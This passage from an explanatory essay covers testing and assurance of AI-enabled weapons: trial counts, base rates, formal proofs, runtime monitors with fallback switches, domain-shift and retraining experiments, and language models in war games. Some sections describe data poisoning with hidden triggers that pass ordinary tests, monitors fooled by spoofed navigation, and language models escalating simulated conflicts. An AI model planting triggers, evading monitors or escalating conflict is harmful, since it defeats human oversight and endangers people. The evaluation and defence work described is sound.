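rounded up to a whole trial. Quality engineers know this as the success-run theorem. Jose (2023) gives two common cases, 22 trials for 90 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence and 59 trials for 95 per cent at 95 per cent. The table uses 95 per cent confidence throughout.

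| Reliability to show | Trials if none fails | Trials if the plan allows one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The documentation for `reliability`, a software library for engineers, gives the same figure of 2,995. At this confidence, the number of trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate, so demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. Testers also have to decide in advance how many failures to allow. If they keep testing after each failure until the figures look good, the stated confidence no longer holds.

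How far to believe a test result depends partly on what was likely before the test. People often overlook this and misread that confidence as a 95 per cent probability that the munition is good. Suppose contractors submit 100 designs, of which 90 have a reliability of exactly 90 per cent and 10 never fail. All 10 perfect designs pass the 29 trials, and so do about 4 of the others. Nearly a third of the designs that pass are therefore no better than 90 per cent reliable.

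Proving that a disaster is very rare can take an impractical amount of testing. American roads see roughly one death per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless car would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that it does as well. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that demonstrating the reliability of such cars could take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive. A munition can't accumulate a test record like this, because each full trial destroys it.

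### What the formula takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they reflect the conditions of use, and that the system stays the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, Strigini (2025) defended the car study as a straightforward inference when neither the system nor the way people use it changes. The inference is sound, but all three assumptions can fail for a learned weapon component.

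Suppose the army records 10 test flights, takes 300 video frames from each, and finds that the recogniser labelled all 3,000 frames correctly. If each frame counts as an independent trial, the test shows 99.9 per cent reliability. But the frames from one flight show the same tank in much the same light, so if the recogniser gets one right it will probably get the rest right too. If all the frames from a flight always succeed or fail together, the army has only 10 independent trials, which show 74 per cent reliability at the same confidence. The strength of the evidence lies somewhere between these two cases, and the army can't work out where from the number of frames alone.

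Shared parameters cause the same problem in a fleet. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) warned in an Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) paper, *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. If 20 munitions each fail once in 100 attacks, the chance that all 20 fail in one raid is practically zero when the failures are independent, but may be close to 1 in 100 when they all meet the same decoy.

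The number of combinations of conditions grows quickly. With 5 kinds of weather, 4 kinds of terrain, 6 types of target and 3 viewing angles, there are 5 × 4 × 6 × 3 = 360 combinations. To show 90 per cent reliability in each, the army needs 29 trials without a failure per combination, or 10,440 in total. To show 99 per cent, it needs 107,640. Adding three kinds of camouflage would triple these totals. A munition with a true reliability of 99 per cent in every combination would still fail at least once in about 91 of the 360 sets of 29 trials, and testers would have to run more trials to find out whether its reliability in those combinations was really below 90 per cent.

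Sparrow and colleagues call this growth a "state-space explosion". It is worse than the example suggests, because a machine's behaviour may also depend on its memory and mission. Testers of ordinary equipment avoid this problem by sampling a few conditions and interpolating. An engineer who has flown an aircraft near the limits of its speed and altitude can infer that it is safe in between, because the same aerodynamics apply throughout. No comparable theory guarantees that a recogniser which works in rain and in sunshine will also work in sunshine after rain, when the road reflects the sky.

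Testers could instead draw trials at random from the conditions the munition will meet. That requires knowing how often each condition will occur, and Sparrow and colleagues doubt that anyone will know this for autonomous systems, even without an enemy. An enemy makes the problem worse by choosing the conditions. A munition that does badly in one of the 360 combinations can still perform well on average, but an enemy who discovers that combination can arrange to fight in it.

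Retraining breaks the remaining assumption. The 10,440 trials tested one set of parameters, so after an update the army has, strictly speaking, no trials of the munition it now owns. If engineers retrain every month, testers need to run about 350 trials a day to repeat them. A computer can run that many recorded images in minutes, but *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) points out that accuracy on a stored test set gives too much confidence because it assumes that future data will resemble past data. Recordings also can't respond to what the system does. A drone may circle a vehicle it can't clearly identify to get a better view, and no stored video contains that view.

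### How a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Even an accurately measured error rate can mislead, because its effect depends on how common targets are. Suppose a detector flags 95 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other objects. If 1 object in 10 is a target, then among 1,000 objects the detector flags 95 of the 100 targets and 9 of the 900 others, so about 91 per cent of its 104 alarms are right.

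Now the army sends the same detector over a region where 1 object in 1,000 is a target. Among 100,000 objects there are 100 targets and 99,900 others. The detector again flags 95 targets, but it also flags 999 tractors, buses and fuel trucks. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9 per cent. With s for the share of targets found, f for the share of other objects falsely flagged and b for the share of objects that are targets (the base rate), the share of correct alarms is

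s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

The detector has not got worse, and both of its error rates are exactly what the test report promised.

To get back to 91 per cent correct alarms in the second region, engineers would have to cut false alarms from 1 in 100 non-targets to about 1 in 11,000. Demonstrating that rate at 95 per cent confidence would take about 33,000 independent non-targets without a single false alarm, according to the trial formula. An army whose test images are half targets will not notice the problem, because 99 per cent of the alarms in such a test would be correct.

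Sparrow and colleagues explain that developers of detectors for rare events nevertheless often train on balanced sets, with roughly equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and reuse the few positive ones they have. The detector may then learn the peculiarities of those few examples. Holding out some data for testing helps less than usual, because the reused examples make all the test sets look alike.

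The same IDA paper uses the example of a Doppler radar to distinguish errors that engineers can fix from errors they can't. The radar detects movement, so if it misses fast vehicles, something is broken and engineers should repair it. Slow vehicles are harder to detect because wind can make other objects look like slow movers. Raising the detection threshold removes false alarms but also loses real targets, so somebody has to choose the balance. A stationary vehicle may be indistinguishable from its background, in which case no setting will help. For most learned components, engineers have no theory for determining in advance which of these situations they are in.

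### Carrying evidence over to a new version

If every retrained version had to be tested from scratch, no army could update a weapon fast enough to keep up with a war. Testers can reuse evidence from earlier versions in three main ways, each of which replaces some trials with an assumption.

Bayesian statistics starts with a probability for each possible level of reliability and adjusts it as results come in. Suppose the army initially considered every level of reliability equally likely, and the summer version of the munition then completed 299 flights without a failure. The army wants to be 95 per cent sure that the winter version is at least 99 per cent reliable. If the old flights count in full, it needs no new ones. If each counts as half a flight, it needs 148 new flights without a failure, and if each counts as a tenth, it needs 268. If they count for nothing, it needs 298.

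The whole saving depends on the weight, which cannot be worked out from the old flights. Engineers can run both versions on the same recorded images and see how often they disagree, which takes little effort and gives some basis for a weight. But agreement on summer images is poor evidence that the two versions will agree on images of netting. More cautious methods start from a weaker claim, for example that there is a 90 per cent chance that retraining made nothing worse, and then use the least favourable starting probabilities that fit it. The remaining 10 per cent chance that something got worse then limits what anyone can conclude until new trials come in.

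Simulation can supply trials in conditions the army cannot stage. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), another IDA document, proposes a method for checking simulations against reality. Testers fly the munition in some conditions, simulate the same conditions and compare the results. They use the differences to estimate, for each condition, the probability that the simulation is close enough to the truth. This is better than a single verdict on the simulator, since one that is good for desert may be useless for snow.

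The method depends on the simulation containing whatever the recogniser reacts to. Porter and colleagues call this a catch-22 because testers can't check that a simulator represents the important factors until they know which factors affect the system, and with an opaque network they need the simulator to find out. Retraining makes the problem worse because it can change which factors matter. The summer recogniser may have ignored the sparkle of fresh snow, so it didn't matter that the simulator showed snow as flat white. If the winter version relies on that sparkle, the earlier comparison with live flights no longer shows that the simulator is good enough.

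An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Armies already rely on such arguments for explosives. According to Sparrow and colleagues, armies field munitions after analyses have put the probability of a catastrophic accident below 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. Showing by trials alone that the probability is below 1 in a million would take about 3 million trials. Engineers instead estimate it by analysing the parts, because they understand how a fuse works and what makes it fail.

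For the loitering munition, the top claim might be that it will not strike a civilian bus more than once in a given number of missions. Supporting claims might be that it stays inside its area, that the recogniser seldom labels a bus as a military truck, and that the abort command works. After retraining, the army can keep the evidence on the area limit and the abort command and replace only the evidence on labels. This approach seems the most useful of the three for a system that changes often, but it assumes that the new parameters affect only the labels and that the people who wrote the argument thought of every important way to hit a bus. The claim about labels is also the hardest to support, because it has no established theory behind it like the physics of the fuse.

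### What a mathematical proof can cover

Formal verification replaces trials with a proof. Engineers write down a property that must always hold, such as "after an abort command the munition never starts a dive", and describe the system as a set of states with rules for moving between them. A program then either shows that no reachable state violates the property or returns a sequence of steps that leads to a violation, which engineers can use to find the fault.

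This works well for simple, hand-written logic. If the munition has three modes, an abort signal that is on or off, and a clock that counts down from 600 seconds, there are 3,606 states, and a computer can quickly check them all. But the number of possible grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has more than 24,000 digits. Ellis and colleagues note that this explosion of states makes formal methods hard to scale to learned systems.

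Mathematicians can still prove narrower facts about a network, such as whether changing the brightness of each pixel in one image of a bus by up to, for example, 2 per cent could change the label to "truck". A program replaces each pixel with a range of values and calculates the resulting ranges through each layer of the network. If the lowest possible score for "bus" is above the highest possible score for "truck", the network will not label any image within those ranges "truck", including images nobody has tested.

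The ranges usually widen at each layer, and in a large network they may overlap even though the label never changes. A more exact method treats each unit separately. In a common design, a unit outputs its sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. A network with 300 such units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Well-designed programs rule out most of these without checking them individually, but the difficulty still grows quickly with network size.

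Engineers can rerun a proof of this kind automatically on every retrained version, unlike a flight trial. But the proof covers only a property that they can express mathematically. White netting changes an image by far more than the 2 per cent the proof covers, and the army needed a learned recogniser because nobody can write an inequality that covers all images of buses in snow and no images of trucks.

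### Monitor, limit, switch and fallback

Runtime assurance avoids having to prove anything about the learned component. Engineers leave it free to act, but put a simpler system next to it that can take control. If the munition has a learned navigator, the arrangement works like this:

1. A monitor reads the munition's position, speed and heading many times a second, preferably from sensors that the learned navigator does not control.
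2. It compares them with a written limit, for example that the munition must not leave its assigned area, and calculates whether the fallback controller could still keep within that limit if it took over now.
3. If the margin is nearly gone, a switch disconnects the learned navigator.
4. The fallback controller, which follows a few hand-written rules, turns the munition back towards the middle of its area. A further rule determines whether the navigator may resume control.

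The calculation in the second step is difficult because the monitor has to act before the munition crosses the boundary. Suppose the munition flies straight at the edge of its area at 50 metres a second, and the fallback controller banks at 30 degrees. The munition then needs about 440 metres, the radius of its turn, to come parallel to the boundary. Half a second of delay adds 25 metres, and a 10-metre position error adds another 10. In still air the switch must therefore act at least 475 metres from the edge. A tailwind would push the munition closer, so engineers have to set a larger margin.

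This design helps a great deal with retraining because the guarantee about the area depends on the monitor, the switch, the fallback controller and their sensors, none of which change when engineers replace the navigator's parameters. The army can prove the guarantee once and keep it through many updates. It still has to check that each updated navigator does its job, since one that triggers the fallback every minute would be useless even though the guarantee held.

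The guarantee fails if the monitor's information is wrong. An enemy who jams or falsifies satellite navigation could make the monitor place the munition well inside its area when it isn't. The fallback controller must also be safe in every situation where it might take over. Porter and colleagues recommend this kind of protection for tests as well as operations, and describe a US Air Force project to develop it for tests of autonomous aircraft. They add that it is much easier to fit to a system built in separate modules.

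Engineers can write limits on area, altitude, speed and time as inequalities, but they cannot write the test for a lawful target that way. A monitor that checked lawfulness would have to establish that the object is a tank, that it belongs to the enemy, that its crew has not surrendered, and that the expected harm to civilians nearby is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. To recognise the tank, it would need a second learned recogniser, which would need its own monitor. The other conditions depend on facts that may not be in the image, and partly on judgement.

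A monitor can still apply substitute checks, such as stopping an attack near a hospital on a list of protected sites or on an object too small to be a tank. It can also respond to the recogniser's own uncertainty. Ellis and colleagues distinguish uncertainty caused by randomness in the world, which more data won't reduce, from uncertainty caused by lack of knowledge, which it will. Unfamiliar netting causes the second kind. But a recogniser can be confidently wrong, and then a rule that stops attacks at low confidence won't stop the attack.

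The method suits weapons that have a safe alternative to attacking. The loitering munition has a reasonable one, because it can break off and crash in an empty field. A gun that defends a ship against missiles does not, because the crew may die if it holds fire.

### Two plans for testing how a machine decides

If neither trials nor proofs can cover everything, testers need another reason to believe a system will behave well in conditions they haven't tried. Both IDA documents look for that reason in the system's internal workings.

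Sparrow and colleagues divide a machine's decision into perception, reasoning and selection of an action. Suppose the munition dives on a fuel truck. It may have labelled the truck as a tank, which is a failure of perception. It may have labelled the truck correctly but inferred that it was part of an armoured column, which is a failure of reasoning. Or it may have interpreted the scene correctly but ranked the truck above a better target, which is a failure of selection. An observer on the ground would see the same explosion in all three cases, but retraining the recogniser would fix only the first fault.

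The paper therefore calls for instruments that record the machine's internal picture of its situation at each stage. Testers could then compare that picture with the facts and with what a correct one should have contained. The picture may be wrong, or it may be accurate but lack something the decision required, as when a car's brakes respond to wheel grip but have no information about temperature on an icy road. Better software may correct a wrong picture, but an incomplete one may require another sensor. The paper also calls for tools that search for areas where a small change in input causes a large change in behaviour, because random sampling would be unlikely to find them.

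The strongest objection to this plan is that it explains failures better than it rules them out. Even a perfect record of why the munition hit the fuel truck gives no upper limit on the number of other mistakes the munition could make in untested conditions. The comparison also requires a standard of correct reasoning, and Sparrow and colleagues concede that no theory yet exists for judging the quality of decisions in general, apart from particular scenarios. For a network that turns pixels directly into steering commands, it may not even be clear where perception ends and reasoning begins.

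Porter and colleagues try to close the first of these gaps. They want testers to obtain a "decision model", a simplified account of which features of the world drive the system's choices, and then try to disprove it. Their example is a self-driving car that appears to detect the edge of the road perfectly. In its training area the ground rises at the roadside, and the car has learned to look for the rise. At a cliff there is no rise, so the car drives over the edge. The testers' account of the car was wrong, even though the car behaved the same way throughout.

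They therefore object to the way many testers hunt for sudden drops in performance. They think testers should look for behaviour that the model failed to predict, including unexpected successes, because officers can plan around bad behaviour that they can predict. If testers of the vehicle recogniser learned that it depends on the texture of the tracks, they could predict that a cover of any colour over the tracks would defeat it. A few trials with green netting would then be enough to warn them about white netting. The best argument for the approach is that no number of ordinary summer trials could give them that warning.

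But a decision model has to be simple enough for people to use and accurate enough to trust, which may not be possible for a network with millions of parameters. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that in 2020 the methods for extracting such models from networks were extremely labour-intensive and had mixed results. Engineers can make the task easier by building the system from modules that exchange readable information, though this would probably reduce performance. Contractors may also refuse to cooperate. Porter and colleagues had encountered programmes in which testers could neither get an explanation of the algorithms nor attach instruments. They reply that the alternatives are exhaustive testing, which is practically impossible, or accepting an unknown risk. Their reply is fair, but it shows only that a decision model is desirable.

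For systems that are too dangerous to test freely and too complex to simulate, they propose copying the training of doctors. A junior surgeon starts with low-risk tasks under supervision, and says what he would do in harder cases before anyone lets him do it. The army could likewise approve its drone for reconnaissance only and have it record which vehicles it would have attacked. If the record is good, the drone could attack with a person's approval for each strike, and later with less supervision. These "shadow" decisions are valuable because they come from real conditions of use, which test ranges seldom reproduce. But they can't show how the enemy would have reacted to an actual attack, and they count fully as evidence only for the version of the system that made them.

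Porter and colleagues advise against weapons that keep learning during operations, partly for this reason. They would rather save new experience, retrain in batches and test each batch before the whole fleet receives it. They also recommend measuring how much time, money and data a system needs to learn something new without losing old skills. But each batch needs a test for regressions, and they see "no clear path forward" to a test that is robust, cheap and quick, and say that even two of the three may be difficult to achieve.

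## Laboratory experiments on changed conditions and retrained models

The figures for the drone's recogniser, 98 per cent on summer images and 40 per cent on snow, were invented, but researchers have measured falls at least as steep in real models. In a laboratory, they can change the ground or the weather while keeping the vehicles the same. They can also run an old and a new version of a model on identical images and count the cases where the new one does worse.

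### Radar images of vehicles on new ground

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms pictures of the ground from radio echoes, by day or night and in any weather. For more than 25 years researchers have tested vehicle recognition on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, and modern networks label about 99 per cent of its test images correctly. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, then trained and tested a network on the remaining 16-pixel-wide strip of ground around the edge. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. MSTAR's training and test images show the same ground, so a network can often identify the vehicle from the ground alone.

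*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a newer Chinese dataset, allows a harder test. It contains drone recordings of 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. Shaya trained networks on the sandstone and bare soil data and tested them on the city, factory and woodland data, where the settings are more cluttered. Random guessing would be correct 2.5 per cent of the time.

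| What the network saw | Correct on familiar ground | Correct on new ground |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Ground outside the square | 75.6% | 6.9% |

On new ground, the network was more accurate when the images were cropped to show less of the surroundings, so the surroundings had caused some of its errors. They may explain only part of the fall in accuracy, since accuracy on the cropped images also dropped by 64 points. But the crop left a square of 80 by 80 pixels around vehicles that typically fit in a box of 45 by 45, so more than two-thirds of the square was still ground. Buildings and trees can also hide a vehicle from the radar or add their own echoes to the vehicle's. The starting figure of 96.8 per cent probably overstates the network's accuracy, because it comes from other images of the same scenes, and images of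 one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical.

Some changes do much less damage. Liu and colleagues tested ten networks on several kinds of change. When the radar band differed between training and testing, the best network still got 89.2 per cent right. Changing the viewing angle did far more harm. For networks trained only on views of vehicles from a drone looking down at 15 degrees, the best score was 63.2 per cent at 30 degrees and 21.3 per cent at 60 degrees. The comparison somewhat understates the harm of changing bands, because the ground stayed the same in that test and a network that relied on it could still do well.

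Using more varied training images, the obvious remedy, can lower accuracy when labelled images are scarce. Shaya gave each network 230 images per vehicle type. Networks trained only at 30 degrees scored 71 per cent at 45 degrees, while those that had half of their images from 15 degrees scored 63.9 per cent. The result might be different with far more images.

A model that had already learned from about 180,000 radar images didn't solve the problem either. It matched the ordinary network on complete MSTAR images, at 99.1 per cent, so a buyer who compared only those scores would have seen no difference. On the strip of ground alone, it scored 79.2 per cent, against 73.3 for the ordinary network.

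### Weather in a simulated city

Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, used a drone simulator to isolate the effect of weather. The US Army and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA funded the work. The team trained six detectors, each on 1,000 images, to find vehicles, pedestrians and two other kinds of object in a simulated city. One detector was trained only on images of clear weather, and the other five mainly on images of dust, fog, rain, snow or falling leaves. The team then tested all six on three sets of images with mixed weather.

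The detectors' scores are F1 values, which combine precision P (the share of detections that are right) and recall R (the share of objects found) as 2PR / (P + R). The clear-weather detector scored 0.68 in clear weather and 0.31, 0.15 and 0.41 on the three mixed sets. On the worst set it found 14 per cent of the objects, and only 16 per cent of its detections were right. The detectors trained in bad weather scored about 0.32 on that set and between 0.48 and 0.57 on the other two, whichever weather they were mainly trained on.

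Each bad-weather training set also contained low levels of the other effects, so it would be premature for an army without pictures of snow to conclude that it can train a model on pictures of rain instead. Simulated snow may also lack whatever makes real snow difficult for a model.

### Whether confidence falls when accuracy does

A rule that withholds labels at low confidence helps only if a model's confidence falls when its accuracy does. Confidence here means the probability that the model assigns to its chosen label. A model is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the labels it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. To measure this, researchers sort N labels into groups by confidence and calculate

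calibration error = Σ (n/N) · |a − c|

where n is the number of labels in a group, a the share of them that are right and c their average confidence.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image models on four satellite and aerial datasets. They trained a simple final layer for each task, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or blur to the test images. Average accuracy fell from 84 per cent on clean images to 34 per cent under the third of five levels of cloud and 15 per cent under the fifth, which covered the whole image. More worryingly, almost every model became overconfident. Between clean images and the third level of cloud, the calibration error rose from about 3 percentage points to 40 for models first trained on satellite or aerial images, and from about 4 to 24 for those first trained on ordinary photographs. The specialised models' confidence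 was therefore a less reliable warning of error under cloud, although the two groups also differed in size and design.

The usual corrections helped little. Rescaling confidence with a factor fitted on clean images left the specialised models' error at 40 points. A more elaborate statistical layer roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues also tried withholding the 10 per cent of labels with the lowest confidence. The benefit shrank to nothing as conditions got worse, because many of the wrong labels had high confidence.

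These models classified whole scenes rather than picking out vehicles, and full retraining might have produced better confidence figures. Even so, a rule that stops a munition from attacking below a set confidence needs testing in bad conditions, because good calibration on clean images is weak evidence that the rule will work in them.

### Detectors for unfamiliar images

Engineers can add a separate detector that compares incoming images with the training data and raises an alarm if they look different. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained networks on one collection of aerial scenes and tested them on others with matching categories. The accuracy of a small network fell from 98.2 to 84.4 per cent on one of these other collections. They then tested whether existing detectors picked up the change.

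Six detectors scored one image at a time. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar image, they ranked the pair correctly in 71 to 77 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This is too weak for an alarm, because a threshold that classifies 95 per cent of one group correctly misclassifies 83 to 88 per cent of the other.

Detectors that compared batches of 16, 32 or 64 images with the training data generally did better, and larger batches helped. But Almansour and Tonguz counted alarms only on unfamiliar batches, so their detection rates don't show how often these detectors would raise an alarm over familiar terrain. Batches suit a reconnaissance drone, which can collect 64 images before anyone acts on its labels. A munition may have to classify a single vehicle within seconds, and 64 frames of that vehicle would contain little more information than one.

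According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), the standard scores for such detectors also fail to count unknown objects that the system ignores. If the recogniser draws no box around a new type of missile launcher, a detector that examines boxes can't flag the launcher, and the scores don't count the miss.

Ngu and colleagues found a similar limit with learned rules that discard suspicious detections, such as a vehicle that overlaps a pedestrian. On their worst set, the rules raised the clear-weather detector's precision from 16 to 54 per cent, but recall fell from 14 to 13 per cent. A commander would receive far fewer false reports but would still not hear about 87 per cent of the objects.

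Viewing angle is easier to handle than white netting, because the aircraft's instruments supply the angle, while no instrument gives a similar reading for netting. Shaya proposes that software compare the angle of each image with the angles in the training data for each candidate vehicle, and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This would not require a better network.

### How new training data can make a model worse

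Retraining often works. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), a team that included members of the US Army's research laboratory, adapted detectors to new regions. The adapted detectors scored 4 to 23 per cent higher on a standard detection measure than detectors trained only on the original region. But the same parameters also have to work in the old region.

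If engineers retrain the recogniser only on winter images, each training step reduces its errors on snow, but nothing penalises new errors on grass. Over thousands of steps the model can lose what it learned from summer images, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. They usually limit this by mixing old images into the new training data. Some trade-off may remain. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) describes one between training drone detectors for fog and preserving their performance in clear skies.

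Gaps in the new data can reduce accuracy even when engineers keep the old data. Shaya trained networks on images of 40 vehicle types viewed from 15 degrees, added images from 60 degrees for only 30 of them, and kept the total number of images per type the same. At 60 degrees, these networks recognised the 10 missing types in 9 per cent of images, compared with 22.4 per cent for networks trained without any 60-degree images. They assigned 89.5 per cent of images of the missing types to one of the other 30, apparently because they had learned to associate the 60-degree view with those types. When the two viewing angles differed by only 15 degrees, accuracy fell slightly, from 71 to 68.6 per cent.

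A similar problem could arise in the army's winter retraining. Units at the front would send back plenty of snow footage of tanks and trucks but perhaps none of civilian buses, and the recogniser could then treat snow as evidence against a bus. Extending a finding about radar angles to camera images of snow is an inference, but it is easy to check before an update goes out.

Wrong labels are another danger. An analyst who labels covered fuel trucks as tanks teaches the model to make the same mistake. If the same analyst labels the test images, the model's mistake will count as a correct answer.

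An enemy may also corrupt the data deliberately, an attack known as data poisoning. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, by Smith, Martinez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, describes two versions. The attacker can change labels to make the model worse in general, or plant a feature that later triggers a chosen error. In one published demonstration, a sticker on a stop sign made a model read it as a different sign. A model with such a trigger can pass every ordinary test because those tests don't include the trigger. The enemy also decides which vehicles an army's drones get to film, although this gives it less control than editing the labels.

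### Counting what an update breaks

A single accuracy figure hides most of this damage. In the following example, an update raises accuracy on 10,000 test images from 90 to 93 per cent.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 8,600 | 400 |
| **Old version wrong** | 700 | 300 |

The update repairs 700 errors and introduces 400 new ones, or 4 per cent of all images. The two accuracy figures show only the difference of 300, which is consistent with any number of regressions from 0 to 700, so testers have to run both versions on the same images and compare the results image by image. They also need to check which kinds of images the regressions affect. If the test includes 500 fuel trucks and 250 of the 400 regressions are among them, the new version fails on half the fuel trucks, which a crew may have learned to leave to the machine.

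Bansal, Nushi and colleagues pointed out in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that, as with the drone's handler, experience with the old version can mislead people after an update, even if the new version is more accurate overall. They measured compatibility as the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right, which in the example is 8,600 of 9,000, or 95.6 per cent. They also added a penalty to the training objective for errors the old version did not make.

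Yan, Xiong and colleagues applied a similar idea to image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021). They called regressions "negative flips" and trained the new version to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images that the old one had labelled correctly. A later method, which *RAGFlip* (2026) credits to Schumann and colleagues, blends the two sets of parameters:

θ = (1 − w)·θ(old) + w·θ(new)

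A small w keeps the model closer to its old behaviour, but it may also give up some of the improvement.

Regressions are most likely when engineers add categories, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). Adding a label such as "self-propelled gun" can narrow the margin by which the model favours "tank", and a slight shift can then reverse even a label that the model gave with confidence. Knowing in advance which cases to recheck would save time. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a signal that would identify such cases in language models and found none that works everywhere.

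Test results can also change even when the model stays the same. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, studied world models, which learn to predict how a scene will develop. Each of their 506 tests paired a physically possible video with an impossible one, such as a solid object passing through a barrier, and the model had to pick the possible one. They ran each test under four settings that varied how much of the video the model used at a time, and counted how many of the four answers were right.

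They then changed only the software that ran the tests and left the parameters of one model, V-JEPA 2, untouched. The first change fixed a scoring error. Accuracy by majority of the four answers moved from 48.3 to 48.5 per cent, but the results of 11 tests changed, 5 for the worse and 6 for the better. The second change altered how much earlier video the model used for its predictions. Accuracy rose to 51.1 per cent, yet 114 tests got worse and 100 got better.

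The number of tests with a correct majority fell from 228 to 226, but the percentage rose because more tests ended in a two-two tie and dropped out of the calculation, leaving 442 tests instead of 470. An army that approved updates whenever accuracy didn't fall would have approved both changes.

V-JEPA 2 did no better than chance on these tests, which may have made its answers unusually easy to change. The other model, Cosmos 3 Nano, reached 70.6 per cent, but its answers also varied with the setting in more than half of the tests. Huo and colleagues studied only two changes, both after the fact, so their figures don't show how common the problem is. They are still a good reason to record the versions of both the test software and the model.

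### Language models in simulated crises

Planning assistants are harder to compare because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different plans. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, repeatedly asked five models for advice in a war game and scored how far the answers differed in meaning. All five were inconsistent, and some answers to the same request recommended courses of action with little or nothing in common. Even with the randomness removed, rewording a request without changing its meaning could alter the advice. For most of the models, rewording could change the advice more than random word choice did.

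Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models act for eight imaginary nations in repeated simulations. All five models they tested escalated conflicts in some form, in patterns that were hard to predict. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies and may behave differently, but repeated runs are still the right way to test them.

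Variation between runs can produce false regressions. If an assistant gives an acceptable plan in 80 per cent of runs on every request, and testers run it twice on 1,000 requests, about 160 requests will get an acceptable plan the first time and an unacceptable one the second (0.8 × 0.2 × 1,000). If testers thought the second run came from a new version, they would report about 160 regressions, although nothing had changed. Testers can avoid this by running each version many times on every request. They can also hold the randomness constant, but then they won't see the variation a commander would encounter.

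### From laboratory losses to error rates in war

Experiments like these can show what causes a loss of accuracy and how large the loss is when the condition occurs. They supply the r for each condition in the formula for overall reliability, but not p, the share of each condition in a real campaign. With Shaya's figures of about 97 per cent on familiar ground and 23 per cent on new ground, a recogniser would be right 93 per cent of the time if 5 per cent of its images came from new ground, and 60 per cent of the time if half did. The army would have to estimate that share from its own operations.

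## Trials on test ranges and in flight

A model that does well on stored images still has to work inside a real vehicle, where vibration blurs the picture, the controls respond with a delay, and a crew has to use the model's output. Trials test the model under all these conditions at once. They cost far more than running a model on a computer, so testers have to choose which questions need a flight to answer.

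### What the Pentagon's guidebooks advise

Two guidebooks from 2025 set out how the Pentagon wants its test teams to carry out developmental testing, which takes place while engineers can still change the design. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers learned components, acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many of them and that rapid configuration changes make the problem worse.

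The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers machines that act physically without continuous human control. It points out that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designers, developers and testers. It offers guidance and best practices, and says it is not a directive.

For the loitering munition with the vehicle recogniser, following the advice would mean that testers join while engineers are still collecting training images. They would evaluate the dataset as well as the model, so they could notice that the images include no snow. They would also object to requirements that no test could settle, such as "recognises vehicles in all weather". If early results showed that the recogniser fails at dusk, they would tell the officers planning how units will use the munition, before anyone builds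 tactics around attacks at dusk.

Simulation comes next, followed by tests that combine live elements (real people in real equipment), virtual elements (real people in simulators) and constructive elements (simulated forces). The army could, for example, fly a real drone against simulated tanks, or test the recogniser on a surrogate platform, such as a crewed aircraft, before letting it steer a munition. In live trials, runtime assurance keeps the vehicle within set limits, while testers try to make the machine fail and record its internal reasoning as well as its actions. Testing continues after the army accepts the munition, because its surroundings and software will change.

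The order is sensible, and a failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. But the guidebook on AI largely leaves generative AI and reinforcement learning to later editions. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by acting and receiving rewards for good results, without a labelled answer for each step. Engineers used this method to train the agents in the best-known American flight trials.

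### Learned agents in a fighter jet

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA used it for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that began in 2019 and took the dogfight, or close-range air combat, as its test problem. In August 2020, agents from several contractors fought one another in simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced pilot, also in simulation.

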